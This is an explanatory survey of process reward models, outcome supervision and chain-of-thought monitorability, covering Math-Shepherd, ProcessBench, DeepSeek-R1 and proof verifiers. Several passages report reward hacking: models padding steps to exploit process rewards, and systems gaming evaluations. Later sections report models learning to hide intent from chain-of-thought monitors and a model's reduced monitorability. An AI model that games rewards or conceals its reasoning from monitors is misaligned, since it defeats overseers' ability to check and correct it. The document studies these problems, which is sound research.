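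With these labels, a PRM choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 44.5% on MATH-500, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. This result supports the 2023 finding with different models and no human labels. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also compared a PRM with an ORM, using Google's PaLM 2, and the PRM's lead again grew with the number of solutions.

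The automatic labels measure whether the model can reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. A model can recover from a mistake or reach the right answer by luck. If it does so 10% of the time after a certain wrong step, at least one of eight continuations will succeed in 57% of cases, and the step will get a hard label of 1. On a difficult problem, a correct step may get a 0 because the model can't finish the solution.

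Wang, Li and colleagues labeled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations per step, and less accurate with more. All the steps came from GSM8K, where solutions rarely reach the right answer by luck.

They also found that a judge trained on PRM800K did worse on solutions written by Llama models than one trained on their automatic labels. They attributed this to the dataset's smaller size and to GPT-4 having written all its solutions, but they didn't test the two explanations separately. Some other evidence suggests that judges take on traits of the models whose solutions they are trained on. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) compared two judges from the same developers and found that a search guided by the one trained on longer solutions used nearly twice as many tokens.

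### Testing whether judges find the mistakes

Best-of-N selection tests a step judge only indirectly, because a program grades the chosen solution by its final answer. A judge gets no credit for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, and doing so may lower its score. ProcessBench, the source of the earlier figures on false positives, directly tests whether a judge can find errors in reasoning. For each of its 3,400 solutions, the judge must identify the first faulty step or say that there is none.

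None of the solutions that Zheng and colleagues used came from GPT-4. At least three experts had to agree on each label, and the researchers dropped about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. Their F1 score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero.

Zhang and colleagues used this benchmark to compare sources of labels, starting each judge from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They also measured how well each judge chose among eight solutions to a problem, averaging the results over seven sets of problems.

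| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, their own data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model that reads each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Training on PRM800K produced by far the best model for finding errors, with the fewest examples, even in solutions by unfamiliar models. So the dataset's labels do transfer, at least for finding errors, and the poor result with Llama solutions may have had more to do with the test or the amount of data. But the model was still unreliable, locating the error in only about 30% of faulty solutions to the Olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH.

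The judges ranked differently at selecting solutions, and none of the four matched a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. This is weak evidence against process supervision, because eight solutions is a small pool and in 2023 the PRM's advantage had grown with the pool's size. Grading by final answer also doesn't measure how well the judges find faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues looked at solutions with a right answer and a faulty step. The judge trained on PRM800K identified the error in 38.2% of them, and the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data in 3.8%.

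They got better results by keeping a solution only if two automatic labels, one from the continuations and one from the 72-billion-parameter model, agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on that data scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the one trained on PRM800K. When used to select solutions, it scored 67.6%, beating the majority vote.

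Their largest judges show the same pattern that Uesato and colleagues had seen in generators. A 72-billion-parameter PRM and an ORM of the same size selected right answers almost equally well (69.3% and 68.9%), but on ProcessBench the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. The two were trained on different data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that step labels matter most when you need sound reasoning and not just a right answer.

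A general model can also judge steps well if it reasons before giving its verdict. OpenAI's o1-mini, which had no special training as a judge, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench. *GenPRM* (2025) applied the same idea to small judges, which write out an analysis of each step. Its 7-billion-parameter version, trained on only 23,000 examples, beat the 72-billion-parameter PRM by taking a majority vote over several of its own analyses. Earlier judges may therefore have needed hundreds of thousands of labels partly because they didn't reason before giving a verdict.

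### Two meanings of a step score

Researchers still use "process reward model" to mean two things. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it as a model that predicts whether each step is correct, as Lightman and colleagues did. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) defines it as one that predicts the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, which continuations measure.

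The difference affects how to combine the scores. If three steps each have a 0.6 probability of being correct given the steps before them, multiplying gives 0.22 for the solution. But if each 0.6 is the chance of success from that point on, the estimate for the solution is the last score, 0.6. Zhang and colleagues found that judges trained on continuations selected better answers using only the last score, while multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better for judges trained on human or model verdicts.

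Estimates from a few continuations are also noisy. A step with an even chance of success will succeed two to six times in eight tries about 93% of the time, so its score could easily be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The Bayesian work of 2026 is an attempt to account for this uncertainty when training the judge. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines step labels with outcome labels, which the 2023 experiments had compared as alternatives.

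Step judges are now also used for tasks where it is less obvious what a step is. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes their use in web browsing and software engineering, and extends them to agents that analyze data. *FunPRM* (2026) applies them to programming and treats each function as a step. It can run the finished program to check the result, but it has no true score for a half-written one, so it estimates one from continuations and then tries to correct the errors in the resulting labels.

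## What reasoning models show about process supervision and its safety case

In two paragraphs, Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision. Outcome supervision reinforces even a bad method if its results look good, so the model may learn to exploit the reward. Process supervision instead rewards reasoning that people have read and endorsed, which should also keep the reasoning easy to follow. Competitive pressure gives developers a reason to skip safer methods that reduce performance, but process supervision improved performance (a "negative alignment tax"), so even a developer who cared only about performance would have a reason to adopt it.

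The team cited Ought's *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022) for the objection to supervising outcomes. Ought, a research organization then working on AI for scientific literature reviews, pointed out that people often trust a result because of how it was produced. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. AI systems that people could trust for the same kind of reason would help with questions whose outcomes come too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy decades from now.

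Ought also feared that outcome-based systems would eventually game their own evaluations. Nobody can fully specify a goal like avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, so developers use substitute measures that can't always distinguish what is good from what looks good. A capable enough system will corrupt the measurement if that becomes easier than doing the task.

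But Ought proposed something more demanding than labeling steps. It wanted developers to split long tasks into short ones that make sense separately, give each to a component with a known role, and limit the computation that nobody can interpret, an approach it called "safety by construction". Ought's objection to supervising outcomes still applies to the 2023 work, but the guarantee doesn't, because a PRM only reads the text that one large network writes and is itself a mostly opaque network.

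The experiment measured only how well a judge selects solutions, so it couldn't show whether a generator trained against that judge would reason more clearly. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, which lists Kosaraju among its seven authors, presents process supervision as directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, although the paper deliberately left out that kind of training. One contributor to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, objected that the results were about capabilities and related to safety only by analogy. The objection is correct, but it shows only that the safety argument was untested.

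### From MathGen to o1

Lightman worked on MathGen, an OpenAI team that started by teaching models to solve high-school competition problems. In August 2025, TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* described the team as instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models. The breakthrough came in 2023, when researchers combined language models, reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of answering. This work, called Q* and later Strawberry, led to o1. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that the first convincing results came in mid-2023. "Let's Verify Step by Step" came out on May 31, 2023, so the two lines of work overlapped.

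They also had many people in common. Kosaraju, Lightman, Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever, who all worked on the 2023 paper, are on OpenAI's list of foundational contributors to o1. Four more people on the list appear in the paper's acknowledgements, two of them for work on its mathematical training text.

None of this shows that o1 learned from step labels. OpenAI has said that it used reinforcement learning and that o1 works through a chain of thought, but it hasn't said exactly what earned a reward or whether a PRM was involved. The best clue is a description of reasoning models in general. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that training effectively searches for the chains of thought that are most useful for reaching a high-reward final answer, and that the model learns it can think whatever it wants without punishment. That sounds like outcome supervision, though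 a step judge could still have helped at another stage, for example by choosing solutions for the model to imitate.

Ahmed El-Kishky, another of the foundational contributors, told TechCrunch that he saw the model notice its mistakes and backtrack. The models of 2021 couldn't do this, which was much of the reason for building a separate verifier. In reasoning models, the generator does some of this checking itself.

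### Why DeepSeek gave up on step judges

The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed much more about its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, on mathematics, programming and logic, using rewards that a program computed. The program checked the final answer or ran the code, and also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

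For each question, the model made 16 attempts. The training method compared each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training discourages a correct first step in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that follows it.

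Step labels were supposed to solve this credit-assignment problem, but DeepSeek overcame it by training on a large number of attempts. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 training steps of 512 each), compared with the 75,000 solutions that people labeled for PRM800K. R1-Zero's score on AIME, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished model, R1, solved 97.3% of MATH-500 with one attempt at each problem, while the 2023 PRM reached 78.2% by choosing among up to 1,860 solutions. Much of the difference came from better underlying models, since DeepSeek's ordinary chat model already scored 90.2%.

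DeepSeek had tried PRMs early on and found three problems. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. The generator also inevitably learns to exploit the PRM, so the developer has to keep retraining it. DeepSeek agreed with the 2023 paper that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions, but found that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits didn't justify the extra computation. It gave no scores for these attempts, and warned that its failure didn't prove that PRMs can't work.

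Other researchers have run into the same problems. *Math-Shepherd*'s method of labeling steps by their continuations becomes unreliable when the model is good at recovering from mistakes. When *Athena* (2025) tried this kind of labeling with a small model trained on R1's outputs, more than 98% of steps were labeled as correct, so a judge could learn very little from the labels.

*Stop Summation* (2025) gives examples of models exploiting process rewards. When the training method added up the rewards for each step, the model learned to write a lot of preliminary thinking, which scored well, without solving the problem. With a different baseline, it learned to put everything into one enormous step. The first failure happens partly because adding scores rewards extra steps, whereas multiplying them, as the 2023 team did, doesn't. The paper's remedy is to let the lowest step score determine the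 credit, but one run that gave double weight to the process rewards still collapsed after 365 training steps.

R1 shows that an answer key is a safer target for heavy optimization than a learned reward model of any kind, but not that learned reward models work better when they judge outcomes instead of reasoning steps. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek rejected learned models that judge outcomes for the same reason it rejected those that judge steps. For general questions, it did use reward models trained on people's preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

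*Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) goes further and questions whether models need step labels at all. It found that reinforcement learning on problems was enough to make reasoning models such as R1 good at telling valid steps from flawed ones. But when models judged their own solutions to hard problems, they accepted many wrong ones. An answer key would catch those errors, but the hardest questions often don't have one.

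### Judges of whole arguments

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek itself was training a generator against a learned judge of reasoning. The task had changed from finding answers to writing proofs, which often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) also reported that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and approved proofs with obvious flaws.

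Their verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. It was trained on scores from mathematicians, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs. The verifier could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons, so the team trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

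The generator then learned to write a proof and assess it. When the output is in the right format, its reward is

*R* = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The self-assessment score depends on how close the generator's own verdict is to the verifier's, and on whether the faults it names are real. If it describes those faults accurately, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own verdict | Reward |
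|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting that a proof has failed is worth more than bluffing, and the best strategy is to find and fix faults before answering.

As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to judge, so the team kept retraining the verifier. The last two rounds used no human labels, relying instead on many verifier analyses checked by the meta-verifier. Using a lot of computation per problem, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on grading by the system's own verifier.

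This resembles process supervision because a correct conclusion gets no credit if the argument is fatally flawed. But unlike the 2023 method, it labels the proof as a whole. It also avoids having to define a step, since the verifier can identify a fault of any size.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction but disclosed less. One of its models reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO. Alex Wei, who worked on the model, told Scientific American that he was on the MathGen team. Noam Brown, who also worked on it, told TechCrunch that OpenAI had new, general reinforcement-learning techniques for skills that are hard to verify. He didn't say whether these techniques included a judge of reasoning.

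Research on step rewards has also continued. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) still fault outcome rewards for giving no credit to correct steps in failed solutions. They also describe PRM scores as often noisy, and their method focuses on penalizing errors precisely while preserving the good steps before them.

The negative alignment tax has therefore held up only partly. DeepSeek found that step judges didn't help enough to justify using them when a program could check the answer. But training depends on judging the argument when no program can check the answer, and developers have adopted this approach to improve performance, much as the 2023 team hoped. The team wondered whether its result would extend beyond mathematics, but the result varies even within mathematics, depending on whether there is an answer to check.

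### Whether the reasoning is readable and informative

DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports the worry that outcome rewards alone can make reasoning hard to follow. Its chains of thought were often difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning, then added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance, a small positive alignment tax. Neither change required anyone to label individual steps.

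Readable reasoning can still be misleading, because a model might settle on an answer for one reason and write a sound derivation that gives a different reason. A PRM would approve the derivation, since it evaluates only the text. Process supervision can therefore show that an argument is valid without showing that the model used it to reach the answer.

OpenAI tested this second property in 2025 by measuring how well a monitor, typically another model, could predict a model's behavior from its chain of thought. In some tests, researchers changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell why the model's behavior had changed. In others, they used problems with only a few possible routes to a solution and checked whether the monitor could identify the one the model took. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only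 actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally more informative. One test of reasoning about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was a clear exception.

OpenAI also followed two large reinforcement-learning runs and found no material decline in what the reasoning revealed. That result favored outcome-based training, but the model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. None of these tests included a comparable model trained with process supervision, so they can't show whether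 it would have done better.

### Training the reasoning or leaving it alone

The 2023 argument was that developers should reward an aligned chain of thought. Two years later, many safety researchers were more interested in reading the chain of thought for signs of bad intent, and wanted developers to be careful about training it. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere made the case for this monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They included Bowen Baker, a co-author of "Let's Verify Step by Step". In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues, including Baker, warned that different training procedures might make the reasoning less revealing. OpenAI researchers had found that penalizing a model for bad-looking thoughts can teach it to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

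In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), the same researchers called monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Developers had also begun to treat some feedback on reasoning as accidental. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected two other models before anyone noticed.

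These positions are in tension because process supervision is meant to improve a model's written reasoning, while monitoring uses the same text as evidence of what the model is doing. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good makes such reasoning weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

In DeepSeek's training method, adding the same amount to every reward in a group leaves every advantage unchanged, so a bonus for good steps has the same effect as an equal penalty for their absence. A defender of process supervision can still argue that rewarding correct steps is different from punishing unwelcome thoughts, but the difference can't be that one uses rewards and the other uses penalties.

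The reply is stronger if it is about what the judge measures. Suppose a PRM marks down a solution for treating a dozen as ten. The model would gain little by hiding that mistake, because its answer would still be wrong. The best way to score well with an accurate judge is to calculate correctly. But if a judge looks for suspicious intentions, a model can avoid the penalty by leaving the intention out of the text and acting on it anyway.

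This distinction works best in mathematics, where a step's correctness has nothing to do with whether the model's goals are acceptable. But even the 2023 labels covered more than correctness, because people also marked steps negative for being "unreasonable". Applied to a reasoning model, such labels could penalize it for trying a bad idea before abandoning it, and so encourage it to write a tidy solution rather than a record of how it found one. The distinction is harder to maintain outside mathematics, because rewarding an "aligned" chain of thought in a task that involves deception or harm means judging the thoughts themselves, which OpenAI now advises against. DeepSeek did something like this with R1, whose harmlessness reward covered the reasoning as well as the final response.

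Shao and colleagues' approach partly avoids this problem. Their verifier grades the proof and self-assessment in the final response but not the thinking that precedes it, so the model has to present a sound argument but is free to explore bad ideas beforehand. Some pressure on the thinking remains because, as OpenAI points out, a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to lead to low-reward answers.
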